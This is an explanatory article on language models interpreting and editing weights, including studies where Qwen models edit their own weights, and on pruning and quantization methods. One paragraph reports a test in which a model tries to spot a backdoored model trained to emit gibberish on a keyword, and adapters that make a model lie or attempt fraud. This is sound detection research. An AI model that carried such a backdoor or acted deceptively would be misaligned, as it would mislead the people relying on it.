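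### How much a model can tell from weights

A person who knows old video games could guess most of the answers in the game-naming experiment from a heatmap of the first-layer weights, without a deep understanding of networks. Each network saw a 10 × 10 board through five input channels, with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", so every weight in the first layer belongs to a known square and a known kind of object. Goedecke plotted the size of these weights as a heatmap with three lines of Python, and Breakout's paddle appears as a line along the bottom.

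Astra can still get some information from the weights. Goworek and colleagues found that Astra and Opus 5.5 named the right game 12 times out of 12, but dropped to chance when the weights were shuffled. Smaller models can also do this to some extent. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got three correct answers from a model running on a laptop, each taking about an hour. Goworek and colleagues found that the same model was right in 38% of 132 attempts, compared with 15% on shuffled weights.

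Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games of their own. Astra recovered the layout of the board every time, including the nine holes in a version of Whac-A-Mole, but it mostly missed the rules. For instance, it inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, but the player has to stand still to hit it. In another game, an asteroid dodges shots from a spaceship. Astra called this game Frogger and never detected that the ship was firing.

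*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion about another test without tools. It describes the model's reading as "local arithmetic plus priors", meaning that the model calculates a few things from nearby numbers and fills in the rest from what it already knows. The paper adds that an edit that raises a score may come from search rather than understanding. That fits the Qwen repair fairly well, since Astra had to test many strengths and columns before one worked. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for weight-space programming, also finds that models lack the precision for reliable repairs.

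Takehi and colleagues suggest that models like Astra could check other models for hidden faults. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the printed weights of two small language models, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish whenever a keyword appeared. When the training included the gibberish examples from the start, Astra picked the right model in 10 of 10 attempts. When the examples came only in a short extra round of training at the end, it was right in 7 of 10 attempts, and random guessing would do at least as well about 17% of the time. In 23 of 32 cases, Astra also correctly picked which of two low-rank adapters made a model lie or try to defraud people. But even when Astra chose correctly, it never identified the keyword or described the harmful behavior.

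## Language models that edit their own weights

Astra repaired another model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing its weights. Later in November 2026, three studies let a language model edit its own weights, also without gradient descent. Fan and colleagues used four sizes of Qwen3.5, Zhang and Li used Qwen3.8-27B, and *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5-0.8B. All three report higher scores in mathematics, but the gains range from about one point to fifty.

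### One session with a 27-billion-parameter model

Fan and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B to find what was costing it correct answers and to repair the cause in its weights, or else to submit no edit. Its main tool was a paired test, in which the edited and unedited versions answer the same practice problems with the same random seeds. In one session, which limited each answer to 4,096 tokens, the model went through these steps:

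1. It looked at its answers to 256 practice problems. The limit had cut off 80.5% of them, but 96% of the finished ones were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound but took too long to reach an answer.
2. It compared its hidden states on finished and cut-off answers and found the largest differences in the late layers. It edited layer 56 and then layer 48 along the direction of that difference.
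3. Paired tests showed that these edits mostly did harm. In one test, one answer became correct and six became wrong.
4. After eight forward passes without success, it guessed that the problem started earlier in the network and moved to layer 8.
5. It averaged the layer-8 hidden states of 20 finished and 20 cut-off answers, took the difference as a direction, and removed 5% of that direction from the layer's two output matrices.
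6. It tested this edit on 20, 30 and then 39 problems. Accuracy rose by 3.3, 1.1 and 8.5 points, and the model submitted the edit.

The three tests are weaker evidence than they look, because each reuses all the problems from the one before. On 490 held-out problems with a 16,384-token limit, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. Fan and colleagues chose the statistical test in advance, and the result was narrowly significant (p = 0.038).

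### Eight more sessions

The larger gain came from a second series of eight sessions, in which the model saw the result of one check on 256 reserved practice problems before submitting an edit. Five sessions got as far as this check. The changes are in percentage points:

| Session | Edit | Check | Decision | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias +3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | Submit | +0.5 |
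| 2 | Five times a measured direction subtracted in layer 63 | +6.6 | Submit | +4.0 |
| 5 | Log decay rate +0.5 in layer 62 | +0.2 | Withdraw | not tested |
| 6 | Log decay rate −0.5 in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdraw | not tested |
| 8 | Time-step bias +0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | +2.5 | Submit | +6.6 |

Sessions 3, 4 and 7 ended without an edit, and the model withdrew in five of the eight sessions. Session 8 raised held-out accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, a gain of 6.6 points (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 8.1). The gain in session 1 could easily be due to chance.

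The edit in session 8 is a single change, repeated in every linear-attention layer. Such a layer keeps a summary of the earlier text in a fixed set of numbers, and part of the summary fades with each new token. In the usual formula, the share that survives one token is

exp(−A · ln(1 + e^(a + b)))

where A is the decay rate, a depends on the current token and b is the time-step bias. Suppose A = 1 and a + b = −4. Then 98.2% of the summary survives each token, and half of it is gone after about 38 tokens. If b rises by 0.5, 97.1% survives and half is gone after about 23 tokens. The model's own explanation was that faster forgetting keeps long reasoning from getting stuck.

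Fan and colleagues write that over the eight sessions the accuracy of the model in use "only rises". This is true, but it wrongly suggests that each edit built on the last. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. Three unrelated results would come out in rising order by chance one time in six. The check would not have prevented a fall, since it gave +2.5 in both sessions 1 and 8. If session 1 had come last, the accuracy of the model in use would have dropped from 63.8% to 57.8%.

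### The smaller models

Fan and colleagues gave the models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters the same task and tools, with one complete session each. None of them improved itself:

- About 90% of the 2B model's code runs failed. It described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights" and made no edit.
- The 4B model made random and poorly founded changes without looking at its hidden states. In all 17 of its paired tests, the unedited version solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none. It kept adding changes anyway, to 240 weight matrices and vectors in total, and withdrew them only at the end.
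- The 9B model also added random noise. It tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show any loss. The edit it submitted lowered its held-out accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

The 27B model clearly made better use of its tests, but the comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of size than it seems, because the models were tested under different conditions. The smaller models had a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. In its one complete session with that limit, the 27B model also failed to improve and withdrew its edit. It succeeded only after Fan and colleagues lowered the limit to 4,096 tokens, which made tests faster and left time for more of them. The smaller models did not get the lower limit or the eight further attempts that the 27B model had.

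### Repairing a damaged copy

A model can fail to improve itself either because it edits badly or because no small edit would help. To rule out the second explanation, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27B model. They overwrote eight rows of the MLP block's output matrix in layer 30 of 64 with random numbers, and the copy then solved none of the test problems. They told the model only that some values were corrupted.

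An undamaged copy of the model did the editing, and only the tests it ran and the weights it read involved the damaged copy. The experiment therefore shows a working model repairing a damaged but nearly identical copy of itself. A model that cannot solve a single problem probably could not have completed the editing session.

The editor first suspected the early layers, and its edits there failed. It then divided the largest weight in each output matrix by the median weight, ignoring signs. In layer 30 this ratio was 1,397, and in no other matrix was it above 163. The editor capped all weights at 15 times the median in that matrix, but also in 19 others that were not damaged. Accuracy on 200 held-out problems was as follows:

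| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Undamaged model | 58.5% |
| Damaged copy | 0.0% |
| Damaged copy, all 20 matrices capped (the submitted repair) | 33.0% |
| Damaged copy, only layer 30 capped | 55.0% |
| Damaged copy, only the other 19 capped | 0.5% |

The editor found the right matrix, but its unnecessary changes to the others lowered the score by 22 points. Although the editor had tested only on text, the repair also raised the copy's average score on six image benchmarks from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

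The fault was unusually easy to see. Weaker noise had barely affected the model's accuracy, so Fan and colleagues used noise 200 times as large as the matrix's normal spread, which a routine search for outliers would find. Noticing it still took some competence. In the 9B model's repair session, its own code printed the spread of every matrix, and the damaged one stood out by a factor of eight, but the model did not mention it.

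### SELFWRITE, where the edited model writes the next edit

Zhang and Li built the loop that the eight separate sessions lacked. In their system, SELFWRITE, an accepted edit becomes part of the model, and the edited model then writes the next one. Each round, or generation, works like this:

1. The current model answers 500 new problems four times each.
2. In eight independent sessions, it studies its right and wrong answers, inspects its weights and writes a program that builds a low-rank edit. Each session allows up to 30 rounds of tool use.
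3. A program rejects any edit that is too large. The change to a weight matrix may have a rank of at most 64, and its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) may be at most 10% of the matrix's own. If a matrix has a norm of 50, for example, the change to it can have a norm of at most 5.
4. The program tests each remaining edit once on a selection set of 500 problems that the model never sees. The set stays the same in all generations.
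5. The edit with the largest gain goes into the weights. If no edit gains anything, the model stays as it is.

Later sessions can look up how earlier edits scored, but not the selection problems themselves. Zhang and Li ran five generations and kept another 500 problems for a final test:

| Model | Selection set | Gain in points | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.95% | | 76.30% |
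| After generation 1 | 75.15% | +1.20 | |
| After generation 2 | 75.65% | +0.50 | |
| After generation 3 | 75.75% | +0.10 | |
| After generation 4 | 76.45% | +0.70 | |
| After generation 5 | 76.45% | 0.00 | 77.75% |

Because the program keeps only edits with a positive gain, the last two models should be identical. The loop therefore produced four accepted edits.

### What gains of one or two points can establish

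With four answers to each of 500 problems, a gain of 1.45 points means 29 more correct answers out of 2,000, and the third generation's gain of 0.10 points means two more. A model picks its tokens partly by chance, so rerunning the test would change these numbers slightly.

*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gives its editing model the rule of thumb that the standard error of an accuracy score is about 50/√n percentage points for n answers, or 1.1 points for 2,000 answers. A paired comparison is usually more precise than two separate measurements, but Zhang and Li give no margin of error for the held-out gain. The margins of error in Fan and colleagues' 490-problem test were about ±1.5 points, with eight answers per problem instead of four. If the SELFWRITE test was no more precise than that, its 1.45-point gain may well be compatible with no improvement.

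The gains on the selection set are probably also inflated, like the scores of the best agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the program picked the best of eight edits. If none of the edits had any effect and each score varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the best would appear to gain about 0.85 points on average. This may be why the total gain was 2.50 points on the selection set but only 1.45 on held-out problems.

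Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, show how far selection scores and test accuracy can diverge. They searched for better versions of small Qwen models by changing the weights, and used 200 problems to choose among 200 candidates. Among the best candidates for grade-school mathematics, accuracy on those 200 problems rose from about 80% to 88%, but test accuracy stayed at about 68%. On MATH500, the search method with the highest selection scores produced models slightly less accurate than the unedited ones. A larger selection set gave better results, so SELFWRITE's 500 problems should help, although it reused them for up to 40 candidates.

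SELFWRITE shows that a model can edit itself over several rounds without getting worse, and the model probably improved slightly. It is weaker evidence of recursive improvement, because Zhang and Li report no comparison with random edits of the same size or with a version in which the original model writes every edit, a comparison that was made for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### Self-WSP, where a very small model edits itself

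Ling and colleagues did make both comparisons, with a much weaker model. In their system, Qwen3.5-0.8B chooses from a list of 318 weight matrices and vectors. It receives some statistics and up to 64 values from the one it chose, then proposes a simple change, such as multiplying certain entries by −0.5. A program tries the change on two batches of practice problems and keeps it if the total number of correct answers rises enough. The edited model then makes the next proposal.

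The best model's score rose from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K, and another's rose from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH500. Some successful edits were tiny, including one that changed 16 numbers and raised the MATH500 score to 24.2%. These results are the best of many runs. Ling and colleagues also tested six runs per benchmark that they had picked in advance, which gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH500.

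The model's explanations give little evidence that sound reasoning led to its edits. In the key edit of a run that reached 61.0% on GSM8K, it multiplied some weights by −1.979, an average it had just read from another tensor. Its explanation was that somebody had mistakenly multiplied these weights by that number and that the edit would undo this. Undoing it would have required dividing by −1.979, so the edit repeated the supposed mistake. The full explanation for another successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", which the model had copied from the end of an answer to a practice problem.

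Of the model's 11,580 proposed edits, 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or broke an explicit rule. When the list of tensors followed the order of the layers, 62% of the valid edits changed the first layer, compared with 2.9% when the list was in random order. The model seems to have picked whichever tensors were listed first, and the first layer happened to contain some weights that were very effective to edit.

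Ling and colleagues then replaced the model with a program that made random proposals. With the list in random order, the best random-search run reached 32.8% on GSM8K and the best self-editing run reached 31.9%. On MATH500, self-editing reached 17.3%. Random search found no improvement with the same number of attempts, but reached 13.6% with about 70% more. The highest self-editing scores came with the ordered list, which they did not test with random search. A random search that favored the first layer might have done just as well.

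Having the edited model make the next proposal was not clearly better than having the original model make all of them. Longer runs sometimes produced better models, but they typically stopped improving. In one run, the MATH500 score fell from 28.4% to 23.4% over eight more rounds.

### Why chance edits can help

It may seem odd that random changes to a trained network would ever improve it. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that better versions of a large model are fairly common close to its trained weights. They added small random numbers to every weight and measured how often the score s rose by at least m:

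δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

θ stands for the trained weights and ε for the random changes. For example, if 30 of 1,000 random versions gain at least five points, δ(5 points) is 3%. This share grew with model size. The better versions also tended to do well on one task and worse on others. This is a reason for caution about the three self-editing studies, which report gains from self-improvement only in mathematics.

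For a model as small as Qwen3.5-0.8B, however, the result predicts that helpful changes should be rare, and they mostly were. Ling and colleagues applied 352 random edits one at a time. On GSM8K, 78 edits lowered the score below the range of chance variation, and 24 raised it above that range. The range excluded the top 5% of chance results, so about 18 edits would have landed above it even if none had any effect. But a few did help. The best one multiplied 4,096 weights by −2 and raised GSM8K accuracy to 22.3%, close to the 22.0% from the simpler of Astra's two published edits.

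It is also unclear how much of the effect Gan and Isola found depends on changing the weights. Their largest gains came from combining the 50 best versions' answers by vote. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, got similar gains without changing any weights, by adding fixed random numbers to the scores of possible next tokens and then selecting and voting as before. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when they changed the weights. They conclude that varied answers, selection and voting are enough to explain the gains, but they do not rule out that good versions exist close to the original weights. A model that edits itself ends up as a single version, with no vote, so its gains should be smaller. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, voting among 50 versions scored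 59.7% on MATH-500 and the best single version scored 48.5%, according to figures that Cendra and colleagues cite.

### Understanding or search

At 0.8 billion parameters, most of the improvement came from search and selection. The model's proposed edits beat random ones on MATH500, but its explanations were often wrong, and an outside program picked out the few edits that happened to help.

The evidence of understanding is stronger for the 27B model. In the repair session, it measured something relevant, named the right matrix and gave the correct reason. In the session that ended at layer 8, it based its edits on measured differences and dropped the edits that failed. But it had help. The tools from Fan and colleagues included a ready-made function for removing a direction, and Zhang and Li suggested the whole method in their prompt, which was to compare right and wrong answers and remove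 the difference.

The 6.6-point edit itself looks more like the result of a search. Four of the five edits in the table of sessions changed how fast the model forgets, and sessions 5 and 6 changed it in opposite directions. Besides the multiplication, the small model's 61.0% edit added −1.979 to the logarithm of the first layer's decay rate, which makes that layer forget about seven times more slowly. The 27B model, however, gained by forgetting faster. Both edits may have been right, since the models and the layers they changed are different. Or a model stuck in a loop may benefit from almost any disturbance of its memory.

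A fair test would compare the 27B model with a program that makes random edits, giving both the same tool output, number of attempts and final check. Neither of the 27B studies reports such a test. If random changes to the time-step biases gained 6 points in one of eight sessions, the model's reasoning would have added little. The repair is reasonable evidence that a model of this size can diagnose a crude fault in weights, but there is so far no comparable evidence that its reasoning can improve a healthy model.

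### Finishing more answers and solving more problems

Accuracy is the share of answers that finish, multiplied by the share of finished answers that are correct. The results of Fan and colleagues can be split up in this way, counting every cut-off answer as wrong:

| 490 held-out problems | Original | Session 2 | Session 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that finished | 66.4% | 71.2% | 73.9% |
| Correct, of all answers | 57.2% | 61.3% | 63.8% |
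| Correct, of finished answers | 86.1% | 86.1% | 86.3% |

The last row hardly changes, so essentially the whole gain comes from the model finishing more answers. The model could also have become slightly more skilled, because the newly finished answers may have been to harder problems. But in many of the loops, it had already found the answer. In one case it repeated four sentences, starting with "The final answer is 6.", until it ran out of tokens.

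In the small model, too, almost every answer that an edit made correct was one the model had not finished before. The edited model's best score on MATH500, 32.2%, is well below the 44% or more that the unedited model reaches with its thinking mode turned off. Zhang and Li do not report how many answers their model finished before and after editing, so it is unclear whether their gain came from finishing more answers.

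Stopping repetition loops is useful but requires little change to a model. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports tiny weight edits that removed most or all of the loops in four Gemma 4 models without a detectable loss on general benchmarks. Often the weights don't need editing at all. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) tested a model that its researchers had shrunk by removing parts of it, and a setting that discourages repeated words raised the number of solved problems from 71 to 86. Another simple remedy is to detect a loop and let the model try again, which the paper treats as the baseline for any weight edit. An edit needs no extra computation per answer, whereas a retry uses more tokens.

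Weight edits can also make a model's finished answers more accurate. In *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026), an AI agent edited a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. The first edit made each pass change the hidden state more. This made finished answers more accurate, but the model hesitated more and hit the token limit more often. A second edit countered these side effects by making five words of hesitation less likely. Together the two edits changed fewer than 60,000 of the model's 1.4 billion weights.

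## Making a model smaller by pruning and quantization

The weight edits of November 2026 changed how the Qwen models behaved but not their size. Engineers make a trained model smaller by pruning it (removing weights, neurons or layers) or quantizing it (storing each weight with fewer bits). Many released models have been both pruned and quantized, and AI agents now do some of this work.

### Choosing which weights to remove

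The simplest kind of pruning sets the weights with the smallest magnitudes to zero. But a small weight can matter a lot if it multiplies a large input. Suppose a unit has the weights 0.1 and 1, and its two inputs vary around zero with typical sizes of 100 and 1. The smaller weight then contributes about 10 to the output and the larger one about 1.

Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Babak Hassibi and David Stork published in the early 1990s, takes this into account. It estimates that removing the weight w_q raises the error by

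w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the error curves as the weights change, and [H⁻¹]_qq is the diagonal entry for w_q in its inverse. If the error is half the squared change in the output and the two inputs vary independently, H in the example has 10,000 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula then gives 50 for the smaller weight and 0.5 for the larger one, so the larger one should go.

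The method also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. If two inputs are always equal and their weights are 1 and 2, deleting the first weight and raising the second to 3 leaves the output unchanged.

H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 27 billion weights it would have about 7 × 10²⁰ entries. SparseGPT, by Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh (2023), avoids such a large H by treating each weight matrix separately and is designed to preserve only that matrix's outputs on some sample texts. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs, H has 16.8 million entries. SparseGPT goes through the matrix column by column, setting some weights to zero and adjusting the columns it has not yet reached to compensate. It removed 60% of the weights of a 175-billion-parameter model in under 4.5 hours on one graphics processor, and the model predicted text almost as well as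 before.

### Why scattered zeros may save no time

SparseGPT can set weights to zero anywhere in the matrix, which is called unstructured pruning. Graphics processors multiply matrices in dense blocks and do the same work whether or not an entry is zero. To skip the zeros, a program has to keep track of where the nonzero weights are, and that can take longer than the multiplications it avoids.

Pruning half the weights also saves less than half the storage. A file can store the remaining weights plus one bit per position to mark which weights are nonzero. This takes 9 bits per original weight instead of 16 for a model with 16-bit weights, and 3 bits instead of 4 for one with 4-bit weights. Since 2020, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip zeros if every group of four weights contains two zeros.

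Structured pruning removes whole blocks of weights. For example, a neuron in an MLP block has one row in the block's first matrix and one column in its second. Deleting both leaves two smaller matrices without gaps, so they need no special hardware. NVIDIA reduced a 12-billion-parameter model to 8 billion by cutting the hidden state from 5,120 numbers to 4,096 and each MLP block from 14,336 neurons to 11,520, according to its article *Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B Model Delivers Unparalleled Accuracy*. These two cuts made each MLP matrix 36% smaller.

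The number of weights alone doesn't determine a model's speed. *AutoCompress* (Liang, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with 3.61 billion weights each. The narrower one, which has more layers, took 35% longer to respond on the same consumer graphics card.

### How Minitron shrinks a model

Minitron is Nvidia's name for a pruning procedure and for the models it produces. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, applied it to Nemotron-4, a model with 15.6 billion weights:

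1. They ran 1,024 sample texts through the model and recorded its activations. This takes only forward passes.
2. They scored every part of the network. Neurons, attention heads and positions in the hidden state got higher scores the larger their typical values were. One of the scores for layers was 1 minus the cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after the layer, so a layer that changes nothing scores 0.
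3. They ranked the parts and cut the lowest-ranked ones out of the weight matrices.
4. They listed fewer than 20 network shapes of the right size, retrained each on 1.8 billion tokens, and chose the best.
5. They retrained the chosen model on more text to imitate the original model's outputs.

The trial retraining matters because a model's performance right after pruning doesn't reliably predict how well it will recover. Muralidharan and colleagues measured the distance between the pruned model's predictions and the original's. When they cut neurons, heads and hidden-state positions, the distance was 6.33 before retraining and 0.37 after retraining on 1.8 billion tokens. When they left the hidden state at full width, the distance started lower, at 5.07, but ended higher, at 0.42. Removing whole layers gave the largest distances, 8.35 before retraining and 0.49 after. *LLM Pruning and Distillation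 in Practice* (2024) also found that removing width gave better results than removing layers when it halved the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

The table compares the pruned model with the original and with an older model of similar size that Nvidia had trained from scratch:

| | Nemotron-4 15B | Minitron 8B | Nemotron-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 15.6 billion | 8.3 billion | 8.5 billion |
| Training tokens | 8 trillion | 94 billion after pruning | 3.8 trillion |
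| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 66.6 | 63.8 | 54.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 58.8 | 52.6 | 52.8 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 48.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 35.4 | 31.6 | 20.7 |

Minitron 8B needed only a fortieth as many training tokens as Nemotron-3 8B, but it started from a pruned copy of a larger model that had been trained on 8 trillion tokens. The saving therefore depends on the larger model being trained anyway. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that pruning reduces the total computation needed to train a family of three models, with 15, 8 and 4 billion weights, by a factor of 1.8.

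### The lottery ticket hypothesis

If a network works well without most of its weights, it might be possible to train only the remaining ones from the start. In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large, randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. They looked for these "winning tickets" by training a network, removing its smallest weights, resetting the rest to their original random values and training again. In small image-recognition networks, tickets with less than 10% to 20% of the weights matched the full network's accuracy.

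The lottery ticket hypothesis has been more useful for understanding training than for reducing the computation it requires. In larger networks, the method generally worked only if researchers reset the weights to their values from shortly after the start of training, not to their original values. Finding a ticket also requires training the full network first, usually several times. Because a ticket consists of scattered weights, it has the same problem with hardware as other unstructured pruning. Minitron, by contrast, keeps the trained weights and builds on them.

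### The newest pruned Nemotron

Nvidia's newest model of this kind is Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from October 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes how the company cut a model from 120 billion weights to 74 billion. Both versions are mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain hundreds of small MLP blocks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them.

In 2024, engineers listed the possible shapes and tried them out. For Bolt, they still set a memory target and listed the possible sizes of each layer, but used gradient descent to select among them. A small extra network assigned a probability to each size, and training adjusted these probabilities to keep the model close to the original while meeting the memory target. The original had 512 experts in each of its 40 mixture-of-experts layers. Bolt has 240 to 496 per layer and uses 9 per token instead of 22.

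The search and the retraining together used 120 billion tokens and took about 64 hours on 128 processors. The average score on nine benchmarks fell from 57.58 to 54.74. Nvidia then trained the model further and quantized it, which reduced the file from 148 GB to 22.1 GB.

Liang and colleagues, also at Nvidia, extended this kind of search to account for speed. Their system measures how long different layers take to run on the target hardware, then searches for a model shape that stays within a limit on response time, memory or both. Under the same limits, its models scored an average of 6.57 points higher than those from a Minitron-style search on a consumer graphics card, but only 0.57 points higher on a data-center processor.

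### Rounding a row of weights to 4 bits

Four bits can represent 16 values, so 4-bit quantization replaces each weight with one of 16 codes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QDA*, give the usual formula, in which s is the step between neighboring values, z is the code for zero and b is the number of bits:

code = round(w/s) + z, limited to the range from 0 to 2ᵇ − 1

To get an approximate weight back, the program calculates s × (code − z). Suppose the weights in a row run from −0.60 to 0.90. Dividing that range into 15 steps gives s = 0.1, and z = 6:

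| Original weight | −0.60 | −0.13 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Weight after rounding | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

No weight in the row moves by more than 0.05, or half a step.

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 GB. At 4 bits, it takes up 13.5 GB, which fits on many home graphics cards. The file is slightly larger because it also has to store the step sizes used to round the weights. Nvidia's NVFP4 format stores an 8-bit step size for every 16 weights, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight, or about 15.2 GB. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Smaller weights usually make a model faster too, because much of the time needed to generate a token is spent reading the weights from memory.

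### Outliers and calibration data

One unusually large weight can make the rest of the row less accurate. If the last weight were 8.4 instead of 0.90, the step would have to be 0.6, and the three middle weights would become zero. Storing a separate step for each small group of weights limits this loss of accuracy to the group that contains the large weight.

Outliers in the activations also magnify rounding errors. In the example, the weight 0.04 is rounded to 0, so if its input is 100, the output is 4 too low. AWQ, a widely used method, multiplies weights that receive large inputs by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. With a factor of 10, the weight becomes 0.4, which rounding leaves unchanged, and the input becomes 10, so the product is the correct value, 4. Other methods rotate the hidden state, which spreads an outlier over many positions.

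To find which inputs are large, the program has to run a small set of texts, called calibration data, through the model. GPTQ, another standard method, uses calibration data much as SparseGPT does. It rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to cancel the error.

The choice of calibration text can make a clear difference. Li and colleagues found that using a model's own answers instead of generic text brought one quantized Qwen model's predictions 30% closer to the original's, but made another model worse.

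Good methods can reduce weights to 4 bits with little loss in performance. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 79.5% on Li and colleagues' tests at full precision and 78.3% with the best publicly available 4-bit method. At 3 bits, the choice of method matters much more. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B fell from 74.2% to 15.5% with AWQ, but only to 65.2% with GSQ, which learns how to round each weight by gradient descent.

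### Training with low precision

Training can also make a model more tolerant of rounding. In quantization-aware training, the forward pass uses rounded weights, while gradient descent updates a more precise copy. Rounding is a step function with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the training code usually ignores the rounding step when it calculates gradients. After training, engineers keep only the rounded weights.

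Nvidia used a version of this for Bolt. It rounded most of Bolt's weights to about 2 bits each and trained the rounded model on 26 billion tokens to match the outputs of the unrounded one. Nvidia chose this much rounding because, in its tests, a larger model with fewer bits per weight did better than a smaller model with more bits per weight.

Low precision can also be used during a model's original training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model whose original training used the 4-bit NVFP4 format. Nvidia also releases 4-bit versions of its models, including the 120-billion-parameter model behind Bolt, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

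### How far a model can shrink

No lossless method can make every file smaller. There are 1,024 files of 10 bits but only 1,023 shorter ones, counting the empty file. If a program shortened all 1,024, at least two would compress to the same file, and nobody could tell which original to restore. By the same reasoning, fewer than one in 500 files of any given length can shrink by 10 bits or more.

Trained weights are not random, so they contain some redundancy. DFloat11, a lossless method from 2025, makes 16-bit models about 30% smaller. But once a method has removed the redundancy, running it again doesn't make the model any smaller, so a model cannot keep shrinking itself without loss.

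Pruning and quantization lose information, and how much a model can spare depends on how much it holds. *Physics of Language Models* (Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, 2024) reports that models trained on invented biographies could store up to about 2 bits of factual information per weight, provided that they had seen each fact about 1,000 times. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris and colleagues, 2025) reports about 3.6 bits per weight for models trained on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn and so can be predicted only by memorizing them.

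For a model with 27 billion weights, these limits correspond to 6.75 GB of facts or about 12 GB of memorized sequences. A 2-bit version would take up 6.75 GB, so if the original held as many facts as it could, keeping them all would leave no room for its other abilities. Most models probably hold fewer facts than that. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits did no harm but rounding to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per weight. But Qwen3.8-27B lost only about one point at 4 bits, perhaps because the rounding methods were better or because the tests required few rare facts.

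### Which abilities go first

Nvidia's results for Bolt show large differences between abilities:

| Benchmark | Original, 120B | Pruned, 74B | Pruned and quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.78 | 88.83 | 86.43 |
| BrowseComp (finding information online) | 71.50 | 70.00 | 66.75 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 61.94 | 53.93 | 50.98 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy (recalling facts) | 25.98 | 21.80 | 16.90 |
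| MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | 51.20 | 55.60 | 52.20 |

Fact recall fell by 35% overall, compared with 5% for science questions. This would make sense if facts take up capacity, since a model can often work out the answer to a science question but not somebody's date of birth. Tool use improved slightly, probably because Nvidia gave the pruned model extra training in it. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) also treats the loss of factual knowledge as a central problem, and reports that its method preserved facts 19 times as well as standard structured pruning. This implies that the standard methods had lost nearly all of them.

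Long reasoning is also fragile, because one mistake can ruin the rest of the answer. If rounding caused a fatal mistake once every 10,000 tokens on average, 99% of 100-token answers would avoid one, but only 37% of 10,000-token answers would. When Li and colleagues quantized Qwen3.5-9B to 3 bits with AWQ, its score in competition mathematics fell from 77.0% to 2.4%, while its score for following instructions fell from 66.7% to 31.2%. Quantization can also cause repetition loops like those Astra repaired in the small Qwen model. One 4-bit model reached the length limit on 12 of 191 long answers, compared with 3 for the original. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) found that retraining a pruned reasoning model has to include texts of about 49,000 tokens to preserve its ability to reason at length.

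Perplexity, a common measure of how badly a model predicts text, can miss such failures. *CompressionBench* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which successive versions of a compressed model improved in perplexity while their accuracy on word problems fell from 88% to 72%. The test had 50 questions, so the drop amounts to eight answers.

### Engineers and agents

Until recently, engineers chose the compression methods, settings and calibration texts by hand for each model. Companies are now packaging compression tools for AI assistants to use. In AMD's *From Commands to Conversation*, the user describes the desired result in ordinary language, and the assistant chooses and runs the quantization tools.

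In Li and colleagues' system, QDA, the agent also designs the procedure. Claude Opus 5.5 combines methods from a library of 21, and a program builds the quantized model and measures how far its predictions are from the original's on texts that the agent never sees. The agent can have the model write long answers to check for loops. After 64 hours of processor time, the agent submits the version it considers best. Across four models, the results were on average 0.9 points better than those of the best public method with 4-bit weights, and 2.2 points better with 3-bit weights.

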